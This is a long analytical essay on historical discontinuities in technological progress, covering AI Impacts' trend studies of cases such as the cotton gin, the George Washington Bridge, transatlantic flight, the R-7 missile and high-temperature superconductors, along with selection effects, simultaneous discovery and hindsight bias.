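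Whitney's cotton gin is famous for boosting American cotton exports. Bill of Rights Institute's *Eli Whitney and the Cotton Gin* calls its effects "staggering" and reports that exports grew from less than 150,000 pounds before the gin to more than 18 million by the turn of the century. Comparing exports before and after the gin cannot show whether growth sped up. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney's cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* adds export figures back to 1780, which lie on roughly the same path as later production, apart from an unusually low figure for 1790.

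An improved 1795 version of Whitney's cotton gin was 23 years ahead of trend in pounds of cotton cleaned per person per day. AI Impacts has no credible figure for the original 1793 design, but it was at most 25 years ahead. Two obscure earlier gins, a foot-powered one from 1747 and Joseph Eve's mill-powered one from 1788, each appear to be more than a thousand years ahead, but that may only be because records of other early gins are missing.

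Pounds per day is also an incomplete measure of a gin's value. Whitney's machine damaged the fibre, but it could clean short-staple cotton, which was easier to grow and had been hard to process. Most plantations had a new gin within five years, so it must have been a clear improvement for many growers. The historian Angela Lakwete, whose book supplied much of AI Impacts' data, nevertheless argues that the gin's history in America was one of continuity. Her work is unusual because very few historians have seriously studied the gin itself, according to the conference poster abstract *Re-Evaluating the Cotton Gin in the Antebellum US South*.

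There is even less evidence on breech-loading rifles, which soldiers load from the rear of the barrel. AI Impacts' *Effects of breech loading rifles on historic trends in firearm progress* (2020) compares the Ferguson rifle of 1777, which fired about six rounds a minute, with muskets of the time, which a trained soldier could fire four times a minute. Some revolvers were about as fast as breech-loading rifles, or faster. AI Impacts did not have enough data to plot a trend, and it did not test the rifles' other claimed advantage, that soldiers could load them lying down.

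### A bridge few people remember as a breakthrough

The George Washington Bridge, which links New York City with New Jersey, opened in 1931 with a main span of 3,501 feet. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* puts it 132 years ahead of trend. San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge is much more famous and has a longer span, at 4,200 feet, but it opened six years later and was only 19 years ahead.

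Part of the reason is that the George Washington Bridge had already raised the record, so the Golden Gate added less to it. The exact leads are uncertain because the record for bridge spans follows neither a straight line nor an exponential curve. AI Impacts divided it into five straight lines and found that eight bridges were discontinuities. Five of them, including the George Washington but not the Golden Gate, remained discontinuities whichever other lines it tried. Grace applies a stricter test and considers only the George Washington clearly outside the earlier pattern.

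### Fame against the record

The table sorts 13 cases by whether people remember them as breakthroughs and by whether they produced a large robust discontinuity on the metrics tried. The judgements of fame are informal.

| | Large robust jump | No large robust jump |
|---|---|---|
| **Famous** | Atomic bomb | Fusion ignition (December 2022), AlphaFold 2, penicillin, printing press, Whitney's cotton gin, breech-loading rifles |
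| **Little remembered** | George Washington Bridge, *Great Eastern*, Paris Gun | Particle accelerator energy, capacity of transatlantic cables, slowing of light in laboratories |

One of the seven famous cases was a jump, compared with three of the six little-remembered ones. This difference doesn't show that fame makes a jump less likely, because assigning the four jumps at random among the 13 cases would give the famous group one or none about 22 per cent of the time. The result also depends heavily on which cases are included. AI Impacts' list of large robust events includes the first non-stop transatlantic flight and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which people celebrated in the streets. Adding those two would raise the famous group's share to three in nine.

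The little-remembered jumps are on the list because researchers were looking for jumps. Nobody has counted the thousands of obscure technologies that improved steadily, so the bottom row can't be used to estimate how often obscure technologies jump. Six examples in the top row are enough to show that an invention can be famous without a large robust jump in the obvious metrics, although better data might move the printing press to the other column.

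### How selection changes the rate

AI Impacts calls its results a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in similar trends. Suppose 50 trends out of 1,000 contain a large robust jump, a true rate of 5 per cent, and volunteers suggest half of those 50 but only one in twenty of the other 950. A researcher who investigates every suggestion would study about 73 trends and find jumps in 25 of them, or 34 per cent. The true rate could therefore be several times lower than AI Impacts' figure of 32 per cent.

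The survey may also have missed some jumps. AI Impacts examined some trends for only part of their history, and an event from a period with poor records is unlikely to qualify as robust, however large it was. Grace adds that suggested jumps often turned out not to be jumps, while her team found many others where it wasn't specifically looking. If suggestions were a poor guide to jumps, relying on them would have inflated the rate less than in the invented example.

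Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the problem by drawing 50 technologies from Wikipedia's articles on the history of technology, which weren't compiled with jumps in mind. The list included candles, condoms and radar. After reading briefly about each technology, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24 per cent of the list. About a third of AI Impacts' trends had shown a large robust discontinuity, so he guessed that about a third of his 12 would hold up under the same scrutiny, which would be four of the 50 technologies, or 8 per cent.

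One of AI Impacts' researchers replied that a third might be too low. Of the eight technologies that both projects covered, Sempere had marked one as doubtful, and three of the other seven had passed AI Impacts' tests. At that rate about five of the 12 would pass, or 10 per cent of the whole list. The same researcher pointed out that some entries, such as robotics, cover many separate technologies and so are more likely to contain a jump. Sempere checked this and found big candidates in 24 per cent of the broad entries and 24 per cent of the narrow ones.

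Other critics questioned Sempere's individual judgements, which he had made without choosing a metric for each technology. He counted petroleum as a jump because its use took off after about 1850, but rapid adoption is not a jump in performance. For transistors he pointed to the MOSFET, the type that made modern chips possible, but the number of computations a dollar could buy grew at nearly the same rate before and after its invention in 1959. Sempere himself suspected that someone interested in discontinuities would see too many of them. Another commenter thought the exercise was of limited use because anyone who searched enough archives would find some quantity that rose smoothly.

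Sempere also estimated a yearly rate. Among technologies that had a big discontinuity, the average wait for one was 88 years, counted from 1750 or from the start of the technology if that was later. That is roughly 1 per cent a year. Multiplying it by Sempere's 10 per cent chance that a technology has a large robust discontinuity at all gives 0.1 per cent a year. AI Impacts also arrived at 0.1 per cent, but the two estimates are not fully independent, because Sempere's 10 per cent depends partly on AI Impacts' results. Still, it is more reasonable to start by assuming that about one technology in ten has a large discontinuity at some point in its history than to assume one in three.

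### Progress in steps, but few large jumps

Much progress looks abrupt even though large jumps are this rare. In a 2005 study of 14 technologies, Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis found that performance tended to stay flat for long periods and then improve sharply. Sood and colleagues later based their forecasting model of steps and waits on the same pattern.

*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) looks for steps in 1.74 million product records from two distributors of electronic components. For each capability, such as the clock speed of memory chips, the study tracked the level that only the best 1 per cent of a year's products exceeded. It counted a substantial advance whenever the highest level so far rose by more than about 26 per cent. In 29 hand-selected capabilities, 49 of the 63 episodes of advance (77.8 per cent) lasted a single year. In three-year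 periods that began with an advance, the first year accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

These percentages are less dramatic than they sound. In a wider sample of 204 capabilities, substantial advances occurred in 270 of 2,449 yearly observations, or 11 per cent. If every year had an independent 11 per cent chance of an advance, 89 per cent of episodes would last only one year, because there would usually be no advance the next year. The observed share was lower, at 77.8 per cent, though the two samples differ. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that they have not compared their results with models of smooth progress or of rare random events. They also note that gaps in the records can make several years of improvement look like one step.

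Large discontinuities could still be rare even if all progress came in steps, because a step that only makes up for the wait before it doesn't put progress ahead of the trend. Suppose a record doubles once every ten years, always in a single day. If one doubling comes only a year after the last, it is nine years ahead of the trend, still short of a moderate discontinuity. To be 100 years ahead after the usual ten-year wait, a step would have to contain 11 doublings, a rise of about 2,000-fold.

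Steps can also cluster in time. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) analysed 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks in nine fields, including superconductors, protein structures, data science contests and Formula 1 racing. In all nine, most attempts fell within long periods without a new record. The longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the next one was likely to take, while more records tended to follow recent ones.

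Yin and Wang compare the number of records with the predictions of two simple models. In the first, each attempt is an independent draw from a fixed range of quality, so the hundredth attempt has a one in a hundred chance of being the best so far. Records become rarer, and going from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 adds only about a third to their number. In the second, each attempt has a constant chance of beating the record, so the same increase in attempts produces ten times as many records. The real data lie between the two predictions. Yin and Wang explain this with a model in which occasional new designs lead to a series of small refinements. For large numbers of attempts, this model implies that a tenfold increase in attempts produces about 7.5 times as many records.

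AI Impacts can miss a large burst of progress because it scores each new record against the one before it. Suppose a record that normally doubles every ten years doubles on time, then doubles again in each of the next two years. Each extra doubling comes nine years early, so neither counts as a discontinuity, but together they put the record 18 years ahead of the old trend. Yin and Wang count attempts instead of years and study when records are broken, not how far each one exceeds a trend, so their results cannot show how often such bursts add up to a century of progress.

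M'Hamdi and Jeong conclude that the timing of records is partly predictable in the short run but much less so in the long run. They tested whether market data could improve forecasts of a capability's next advance. Their first model used four facts about the capability's own history, such as how recently it had advanced. They then added twenty indicators of the product mix, competition between manufacturers and changes in the range of products on sale. They trained each version on earlier years and used it to predict the next, for each year from 2005 to 2023.

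The extra indicators made the forecasts worse in 15 of the 19 years. Each year's score was how often the model gave a higher probability to a case where an advance followed than to one where it did not, and the indicators lowered this score by about four percentage points on average. They also made the model overconfident. Of 40 cases it gave a 30 to 40 per cent chance of an advance, only 10 per cent had one. The model had very little data to learn from in some early tests, and the catalogues contain no sales figures or transaction prices, which might have been more informative.

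## Why real jumps happen, and which could be seen coming

Four of the ten events behind AI Impacts' large robust discontinuities were new ways of getting something across the Atlantic: two telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight and the first intercontinental missile. Grace points out that an ocean makes jumps more likely, because a vehicle without the range to cross it cannot set a speed record for the crossing.

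### Aeroplanes were fast before they could cross

Ships got faster gradually. The *Great Western* averaged 16 kilometres an hour, or about 8.7 knots, on its first crossing in 1838, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Crossing the Atlantic*. Transport Geography's *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes* reports that crossings shortened from more than ten days in the late 1830s to about six by the 1870s. By 1909 the fastest liner averaged about 26 knots, so the record had risen by roughly a quarter of a knot a year.

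In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* gives their speed as 106 knots, four times that of the fastest liner and 351 years ahead of the trend.

The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, which liners averaged in 1909. Even with enough range to cross the Atlantic, it would have been at most six years ahead of the ships. The jump in 1919 was much larger because aeroplanes had been getting faster for 16 years before they could make the crossing.

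An invented example shows how the delay creates the jump. Ships cross an ocean at 25 knots and gain a quarter of a knot each year. A new type of aircraft flies at 20 knots and gets 10 per cent faster each year. But it can fly only 100 miles and the ocean is 1,600 miles wide, so its range must double four times before it can cross.

| Aircraft's range | Year it first beats the ships | Aircraft's speed (knots) | Ships' speed (knots) | Years ahead of trend |
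|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient from the start | 3 | 27 | 26 | 3 |
| Doubles every 2 years | 8 | 43 | 27 | 63 |
| Doubles every 3 years | 12 | 63 | 28 | 139 |
| Doubles every 4 years | 16 | 92 | 29 | 252 |

The aircraft's speed follows the same smooth curve in every row. When range is no obstacle, the aircraft overtakes the ships by about a knot, and only the record's growth rate changes. The jump is larger when the aircraft takes longer to gain enough range, because its speed keeps rising in the meantime.

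Someone who followed aviation before the First World War could have forecast much of the 1919 jump in flight distance. The longest flight rose from 146 miles in 1909 to 635 in 1913 and 1,181 in June 1914. On an exponential trend, the record would have passed 1,600 miles in early 1915, and on a linear one, in the spring of 1916. Both dates are three or four years too early, but the war explains at least part of the delay, since the *Daily Mail* suspended its prize for crossing the Atlantic until the fighting ended.

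The size of the jump was also foreseeable. In February 1914 the pilot Karl Ingold flew 1,056 miles in 16 hours and 20 minutes, an average of 56 knots. A crossing in 1916 at only that speed would have been twice as fast as a liner and about 115 years ahead of trend at the ships' usual rate of progress.

Such a forecast requires watching the right precursor trend. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Nuño Sempere argues that nobody could have predicted rocket journeys round the Earth by extrapolating the speed of ships. The forecaster must also judge whether the precursor will keep improving. Contact prediction improved quickly until 2018 but had stalled by the time AlphaFold 2 appeared.

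### A missile cannot cross an ocean slowly

The Soviet Union first tested its R-7 missile successfully in August 1957. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates the missile's speed at about 10,000 knots, compared with 288 knots for the previous record-holder, a 1945 airliner. That puts it about 500 years ahead of trend. The missile could deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York in 24 minutes, down from about 14 hours.

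The missile's speed is uncertain, but physics guarantees a large discontinuity. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then coasts like a thrown ball, so its range depends on its speed. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, the greatest possible range is:

range = v² / g

Here v is the speed when the engine stops and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A range of 1,600 miles requires a speed of about 5 kilometres a second, of which the horizontal part is about 7,000 knots. Any ballistic missile that could cross the Atlantic was therefore going to be more than twenty times as fast as a 288-knot aircraft. To be less than 100 years ahead of trend, it would have had to fly slower than 2,314 knots, and AI Impacts calculates that at such speeds it would have fallen to earth within 300 kilometres.

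Germany's V-2 was already a visible precursor to a rocket that could cross the Atlantic. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018), V-2s reached 85 kilometres in 1942 and 175 kilometres in 1944. A rocket that can climb 175 kilometres straight up can travel about twice as far horizontally, or 350 kilometres. Crossing the Atlantic takes about seven times that range, but only about 2.7 times the speed, because range grows with the square of speed.

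An engineer in 1944 could therefore have calculated roughly how large the jump would be, but the date was much harder to predict. The V-2's altitude doubled in two years, and three more doublings at that pace would have produced a transatlantic missile in about 1950, seven years too early. Two wartime flights are also very little evidence for a trend.

Grace adds that the jump required rockets to be improving faster than aircraft. If aircraft had reached missile speeds first, the R-7 would not have been a discontinuity.

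### A modest discovery before the large one

The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose slowly for most of the twentieth century, from 4.2 kelvin in 1911. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts the average rise at 0.41 kelvin a year. The surprising ceramic of 1986, which Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller made from lanthanum, barium, copper and oxygen, reached 35 kelvin and was 26 years ahead of trend. The related compound of 1987, with yttrium in place of lanthanum, reached 93 kelvin:

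(93 − 35) / 0.41 − 1 ≈ 140 years ahead

Nothing in the temperature record before 1986 suggested that a jump in superconducting temperatures was coming. Most researchers had been working on metal alloys, while Bednorz and Müller had concentrated since 1983 on oxides containing copper. Their 1986 result gave other physicists good reason to expect more, because it exceeded the supposed theoretical limit of about 30 kelvin and came from a class of materials with many untested relatives. But it did not show how large the next step would be, and it came only about a year before that step. The discovery of fission gave more notice, coming more than six years before the first bomb.

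The new class of material was a better clue that a larger jump was coming than the 26-year lead was. Niobium nitride had been 14 years ahead of trend in 1941, but no larger jump followed for 45 years.

Grace guesses that the new class contained many unremarkable compounds, which may explain why the less impressive ceramic came first. If she is right, the first discovery in other new classes of material may also be modest, and could warn of a later jump.

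### Records that nobody else had reason to break

Iron made the size of the *Great Eastern* possible. The Royal Navy's longest wooden warships, built at about the same time, were 335 feet long, and the strain opened their seams. Brunel's ship was 692 feet long, with a double iron hull and internal walls for strength. But the ship wasn't profitable. Brunel meant it to carry 4,000 passengers to Australia without refuelling, and there was never enough traffic on the route. Its first voyage to America earned $120,000, when the company had expected $700,000.

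Other shipowners had little reason to build ships as large. The Great Ocean Liners' *The Evolution of Size* lists the *Great Eastern* at 18,915 gross tons, a measure of internal volume. The *City of Paris* of 1889 measured 10,499 gross tons, and the *Kaiser Wilhelm der Grosse* of 1897 measured 14,349. No ship exceeded the *Great Eastern* in gross tonnage until 1901 or in passenger capacity until 1913.

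The jump looks smaller when measured against these later ships. An exponential curve from the *Great Western* (1,340 tons, 1838) to the *Mauretania* (31,938 tons, 1907) reaches the *Great Eastern*'s tonnage in about 1896, which makes the ship nearly 40 years early rather than four centuries. This estimate uses information that nobody had in 1858, but it gives a better idea of how far ahead of later demand Brunel was.

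The Paris Gun was designed for range at the expense of almost everything else. Its 120-kilogram shell contained only 7 kilograms of explosive, its barrel wore out after 65 shots, and it could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. The German army fired 351 shells from it and killed 256 people. The army wanted to frighten Parisians, but most artillery is meant to destroy particular targets. Great range or altitude is little use for that without accuracy.

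Usefulness can also explain an extreme design. The George Washington Bridge crosses one of the world's busiest stretches of water for traffic. Its engineer, Othmar Ammann, left out the usual stiffening because of an unconfirmed theory that a long deck's weight helps keep it steady. The span was about 350 times as long as the deck was thick, compared with about 60 times for most long suspension bridges. Grace mentions both the demand and the theory, but is not sure what made the bridge so exceptional.

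Past records would not have revealed any of these projects. A well-informed engineer might have known that a much larger ship or a much longer-range gun was feasible, but predicting the jump also meant predicting that somebody would pay for it. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Sempere treats the *Great Eastern* as evidence that one person who disregards economic incentives can cause a discontinuity.

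### A cable either works or it doesn't

Until 1858, a message from New York to London went by ship and took more than a week. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* estimates that the first telegraph cable was 2,085 years ahead of trend and that the improved cable of 1866 was another 1,335 years ahead. An unfinished cable can't carry messages across the ocean, so when the cable the *Great Eastern* was laying in 1865 snapped after 1,062 miles, transatlantic messages got no faster. The 1866 cable reached Newfoundland, and operators apparently began sending messages in less than a day.

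The size of the first jump depends on the length of the message, and AI Impacts' estimates are for a message of 140 characters. According to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018), Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting took 16 hours to send, and President Buchanan's 149-word reply took ten. Grace calculates that at the Queen's rate of about six words an hour, a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. Because the signals were weak, one engineer raised the voltage, which ruined the insulation, and the cable failed within weeks.

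Measures of capacity rose much more smoothly. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no discontinuity of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015 in bandwidth multiplied by distance, which measures how much information a link can carry and how far. According to a notice on the page, it contains uncorrected errors, but they probably don't affect this conclusion.

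Telegraphs already worked on land, so an observer in 1857 could have predicted that a working transatlantic cable would reduce the delay for short messages from days to hours. The date of success depended on money and luck. The American businessman Cyrus Field led five attempts in nine years, and after the 1858 failure he could not raise enough capital to try again until 1864.

### Which metrics jump most

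AI Impacts sorted its 38 trends by what they measure. A feature, such as the size of a ship, is desirable but is not the main purpose of the work. A performance measure, such as the amount of cotton one person can clean in a day, is closer to that purpose.

| Type of metric | Trends | Discontinuities | Average per trend | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products | 16 | 73 | 4.6 | 13 |
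| Technical features, such as light intensity | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 4 |
| Performance of products | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 2 |
| All others | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 1 |

Product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities per trend, and the other metrics averaged 0.7. The contrast is smaller if we count the trends with at least one discontinuity, which include 13 of the 16 product features (81 per cent) and 7 of the 22 other metrics (32 per cent).

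A few subjects also contribute much of the total. Two measures of warship size account for 17 discontinuities, and four overlapping measures of building height account for at least 20 more. AI Impacts probably classed all of these as product features, in which case they make up at least half of the 73. All 17 warship discontinuities disappear if the analyst fits a hyperbola instead of a line or an exponential curve.

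Shipowners want profit and armies want to destroy targets, so both usually stop well short of the largest ship or the longest-range gun that engineers could build. Someone with unusual aims can therefore break the record by a wide margin.

### What happened after the jumps

In 14 of the 15 trends with a sharp change in growth rate, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace suggests that if this quick observation holds up, someone who sees a discontinuity should expect more rapid progress.

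Part of the link between acceleration and discontinuity is arithmetic. Discontinuities are measured in years of progress at the old rate, so a sharp enough acceleration will almost always produce one. The record temperature for superconductivity rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the jump and by 5.7 afterwards, so one year at the new rate equalled 14 years at the old one. A record set after one such year would be 13 years ahead of the old trend and would count as a moderate discontinuity, even if the faster progress was smooth.

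Only some discontinuities lead to lasting rapid progress. After aeroplanes took the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, it rose from 106 knots in 1919 to 288 knots in 1945. That is 7 knots a year, nearly thirty times the rate of increase under ships. Missiles seem to have had no such effect, since AI Impacts believes that modern ones cross the ocean at about the same speed as the first. The *Great Eastern* remained the longest ship for four decades.

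Some bursts of progress end quickly. In about a century, Egypt's builders raised the record height for a structure from 13 metres to 146.5 metres with five pyramids, and nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. The record temperature for superconductivity passed 130 kelvin in 1993. Parallax's blog post *the ceiling* reports that the record at normal atmospheric pressure then stayed at 133 kelvin for 33 years. If it had risen by 5.7 kelvin a year, it would have reached room temperature in about 2021.

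The cause of a jump therefore predicts later progress better than its size does. A technology that was already improving quickly before it set the record will probably keep improving for a while, but a single extravagant project gives no reason to expect another.

### Do heavily contested records move smoothly?

Many people who expect gradual progress argue that competition prevents jumps. If a lot of skilled people are trying to improve a metric, they will find the easy gains early and use each new idea as soon as it works. Large gains should remain only in metrics that few people care about.

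AI Impacts concludes that the history of Atlantic crossing records weakly supports a link between discontinuities and neglected metrics. Shipping companies competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest passenger liner in regular service. Between 1841 and 1909 only one record, set by the *Oregon* in 1884, was at least ten years ahead of trend, and only barely. Airlines later paid less attention to crossing records. In 1979 a type of aircraft introduced in 1965 set the record for the fastest subsonic crossing, apparently with little planning, so someone could probably have set it years earlier.

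The low figure for product performance, 0.3 discontinuities per trend, also supports this, but it comes from only six trends. If product features and performance measures were equally likely to jump, a gap at least as wide as the one observed (13 of 16 features against two of six performance measures) would still arise by chance about one time in twenty. AI Impacts also did not measure how much effort went into each metric, and Grace lists the effect of effort as a question still to investigate.

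The argument is also limited, because competitors can use up the gains from methods they already have, but not from a method that does not yet work or cannot yet meet the conditions for entry. Decades of competition made liners improve smoothly, but did not stop an aeroplane from beating them fourfold in 1919.

Airspeed records, among the most fiercely contested in engineering, also contain a jump. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* found steady growth of 16 miles an hour a year until 1956, when a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, set a record 19 years ahead of trend. Growth then averaged 129 miles an hour a year until 1965. The official records AI Impacts used appear to cover only aircraft that can take off under their own power. Chuck Yeager had already flown faster than the Delta 2 in December 1953, reaching 1,650 miles an hour in a rocket plane that a bomber carried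 into the air.

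## How hindsight distorts the record in both directions

Official records can leave out important steps, as the airspeed records did with Yeager's flight, but people forget far more. They tend to remember one date and one name instead of years of gradual work. People who go back to the data can make the opposite mistake and see a smooth path to the event, even though nobody at the time could have followed it.

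### Why people remember gradual progress as sudden

Announcements tend to come when a quantity passes a round number. Suppose a machine's gain starts at 0.01 and doubles every two years. It takes about 13 years to reach 1 and stays below 0.1 for the first half of that time. Newspapers have little to report until the end, so most readers first hear of the machine when its gain reaches 1. Much of the public first heard of laser fusion this way in December 2022, although NIF's larger leap had come the year before.

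Outsiders also miss the precursors. Few people outside biology had any reason to follow the contact predictions that were improving before AlphaFold. Even experts can be outsiders. American and Soviet mathematicians worked in partial isolation during the Cold War. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* describes how Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When contact resumed around 1990, decades of Soviet progress on such problems reached him all at once.

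People also mistake adoption for invention. The sociologist William Ogburn treated a technology's origins, diffusion and effects as separate subjects, according to *Innovation Without the Word* (2013), but popular history often gives all three the same date. Alexander Fleming noticed penicillin in 1928, but its supply did not rise suddenly until more than a decade later. The share of people who use a product often follows an S-shaped curve, with a steep middle, even if the product never improves.

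### How common is simultaneous discovery?

Popular history also tends to credit one person with an advance that several were close to making. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, hours before his rival Elisha Gray reached the patent office. The legal dispute cost millions of dollars before Bell's side won in 1879, according to the writer Brian Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily (2025).

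Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and does not depend on any one inventor. The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961 and proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiple, and that those made only once need explaining (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, cites surveys of hundreds of significant technologies, almost all of which were invented by two or more teams at nearly the same time. Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* checks about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 and also finds that multiple invention was very common.

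Lists of this kind show that simultaneous discovery is possible, but they leave out the ordinary ideas that only one person had. New Things Under the Sun collects studies that include them, and the rates of simultaneous discovery are much lower. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If respondents were halfway through their projects on average, this would eventually happen to about 2.5 per cent of projects. Among biologists working out protein structures by experiment between 1999 and 2017, the figure was 2.9 per cent. For American patents, formal disputes over who invented first suggest a rate of only 0.02 per cent.

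At a rediscovery rate of 2 to 3 per cent a year, there is a better than even chance that nobody else would publish a given idea within twenty years. But scientists usually stop working on a problem when someone else announces the answer, so the record lacks some rediscoveries that would otherwise have happened.

The First World War reduced this difficulty by cutting scientists off from their colleagues on the other side. Citations to enemy research fell by 85 per cent relative to their pre-war share, and the titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike each year. If scientists everywhere had been close to the same discoveries, one would expect the titles to diverge less. The evidence is indirect, though, because titles indicate a paper's topic better than its findings, and each side had its own wartime problems to work on.

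The high and low rates are compatible because they describe different kinds of problem. Suppose each team has a one in ten chance of solving a problem in a given year. The chance that at least two succeed that year is 82 per cent if 30 teams are working on it, but under 3 per cent if only three are. Famous inventions probably resemble the 30-team case, since many people try to solve a problem they know is important.

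Merton (1963) recognized this limit himself in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. Historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others tried and failed, so nobody can say how many researchers it takes to make success likely. He also noted that a discovery can go unnoticed until someone repeats it. One example is Ida Noddack's 1934 suggestion that uranium nuclei were breaking up.

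All this is strong evidence against the lone-genius story, but it doesn't help much in judging whether performance jumped. Teams in Paris and New York independently measured the neutrons from fission within weeks of each other in 1939, and fission still led to the largest jump of the three main cases. AlphaFold 2 had no close rival in 2020, but it was probably only 5 to 13 years ahead of trend.

### Gradual accumulation or rare leaps?

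Historians of technology also dispute where inventions come from. Abbott Payson Usher, in *A History of Mechanical Inventions*, described invention as a cumulative process. Somebody notices a problem, earlier work supplies the elements of a solution, an act of insight combines them, and others then revise the result. George Basalla argued in *The Evolution of Technology* (1988) that every new artefact descends from an older one. He traced Whitney's cotton gin to the Indian *charkha*, which squeezed the seeds out of cotton between two rollers.

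Joel Mokyr objected that some inventions have no such ancestry. In *The Lever of Riches* (1990), he called these macroinventions, radical new ideas without clear precedent, and distinguished them from microinventions, the small steps that improve existing techniques. He accepted that microinventions account for most productivity gains, but thought their returns would eventually diminish without new macroinventions.

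The maser, the microwave forerunner of the laser, fits neither side perfectly. According to the historian Joan Bromberg, whom Potter cites in an essay quoted by (Roughly) Daily, its scientific and technological ingredients were available for decades before Charles Townes thought of combining them. Usher's account allows for this delay because it includes an act of insight, but the delay means that the accumulation of ingredients does not determine when an invention appears. Fission similarly went undiscovered for years after physicists had the equipment to find it.

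Neither side's evidence settles whether progress is discontinuous, meaning years ahead of trend. An invention can build on a long line of earlier ones and still put a record centuries ahead of trend. The Wright brothers' aeroplane was a better candidate for a macroinvention than Alcock and Brown's modified bomber, but the bomber produced the jump in the speed of Atlantic crossings.

### How to make almost any jump disappear

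Critics of studies like AI Impacts' argue that a researcher who looks hard enough can always make progress seem smooth. The argument has four premises:

1. There are many ways to measure a technology, such as its speed, weight, output or cost.
2. Some of these metrics will probably rise smoothly through any given event, whatever happened to the others.
3. An analyst who knows the outcome can keep searching until one of them turns up.
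4. Every change takes some time, so even the steepest curve looks smooth if the analyst magnifies it enough.

A smooth metric found afterwards is therefore no evidence that anyone could have predicted the event. The claim that progress is always continuous in some respect is also almost impossible to refute, so it is useless for forecasting.

The second and third premises are most damaging together. If each metric has a one in five chance of looking smooth by luck, an analyst who tries ten independent metrics has an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one that looks smooth. Real metrics overlap, which lowers the chance, but the analyst can raise it by also varying the period and the shape of the curve.

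The fourth premise is true but easier to deal with. In an atomic bomb, the number of neutrons roughly doubles from one generation to the next, so a graph marked in billionths of a second would show the explosion as steady exponential growth. That steadiness doesn't help anyone who needs months or years to prepare. Measuring a jump by how many years of past progress it equals rules out timescales that short, though the appropriate timescale still depends on how much notice people need.

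Grace replies to the general objection by arguing that metrics without abrupt changes are useful because people can extrapolate them, and that finding such metrics can help avoid surprises. Her example is the atomic bomb, which cost roughly as much per unit of energy as conventional explosives.

But no one appears to have tracked that metric in advance, and Grace found surprisingly little information on the cost of explosives before the Second World War. Even a good record would have been falsely reassuring. Someone who extrapolated flat costs from 1938 would have been roughly right about the price of explosive energy in 1945 but would have had no warning that one aircraft could destroy a city.

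Her reply works better as a hypothesis about the next technology. She guesses that progress becomes more continuous as metrics get closer to what people care about, though she says the bomb may be an exception once delivery costs are counted. Researchers can test this by choosing such metrics now and checking whether progress on them stays smooth. They can use past cases to choose the metrics, but not also to test the hypothesis.

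Some critics would rather study the underlying physics than trends. Long before 1945, Aston's measurements of atomic masses showed how much energy nuclear reactions could release, which a graph of chemical explosives could not have shown. But the measurements did not show when that energy would be released, and it is much easier to pick them out as important when one already knows about the bomb.

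### Fischhoff's experiments

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was, after learning that it happened. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper), Fischhoff calls the sense that the outcome was more or less inevitable "creeping determinism".

In the first of three experiments, about 370 students in Israel read 150-word descriptions of obscure events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each description came with four possible outcomes. One group estimated the probability of each outcome without knowing what had happened. Four other groups read the same text with a final sentence that presented one outcome as true. Each group was given a different outcome, so three of the four received false information.

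Students who did not know the result of the war gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average. Those who read that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. In all 24 such comparisons, people who were told an outcome rated it as more likely than people who were not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Learning the outcome roughly doubled its perceived odds, and the effect was stronger for outcomes that had seemed improbable.

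The students' beliefs about the result also affected which facts they thought mattered. They rated the relevance of a statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" on a seven-point scale. Students who did not know the result rated it 4.3, those who believed the British had won 5.8, and those who believed the Gurkas had won 4.1. Accounts of the bomb can be distorted in the same way. Noddack's paper and Szilard's patent now look like clear warnings, while the elements that Szilard wrongly favoured seem like minor details.

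Knowing the outcome still influenced students who were asked to disregard it, so the effect is probably not just learning from the outcome, as a forecaster should. In his second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as if they did not know what had happened. The reported outcome still gained 9.2 points on average, which was not significantly less than in the first experiment. In the third, 94 students estimated what people without the information would say, and the gap was 8.7 points.

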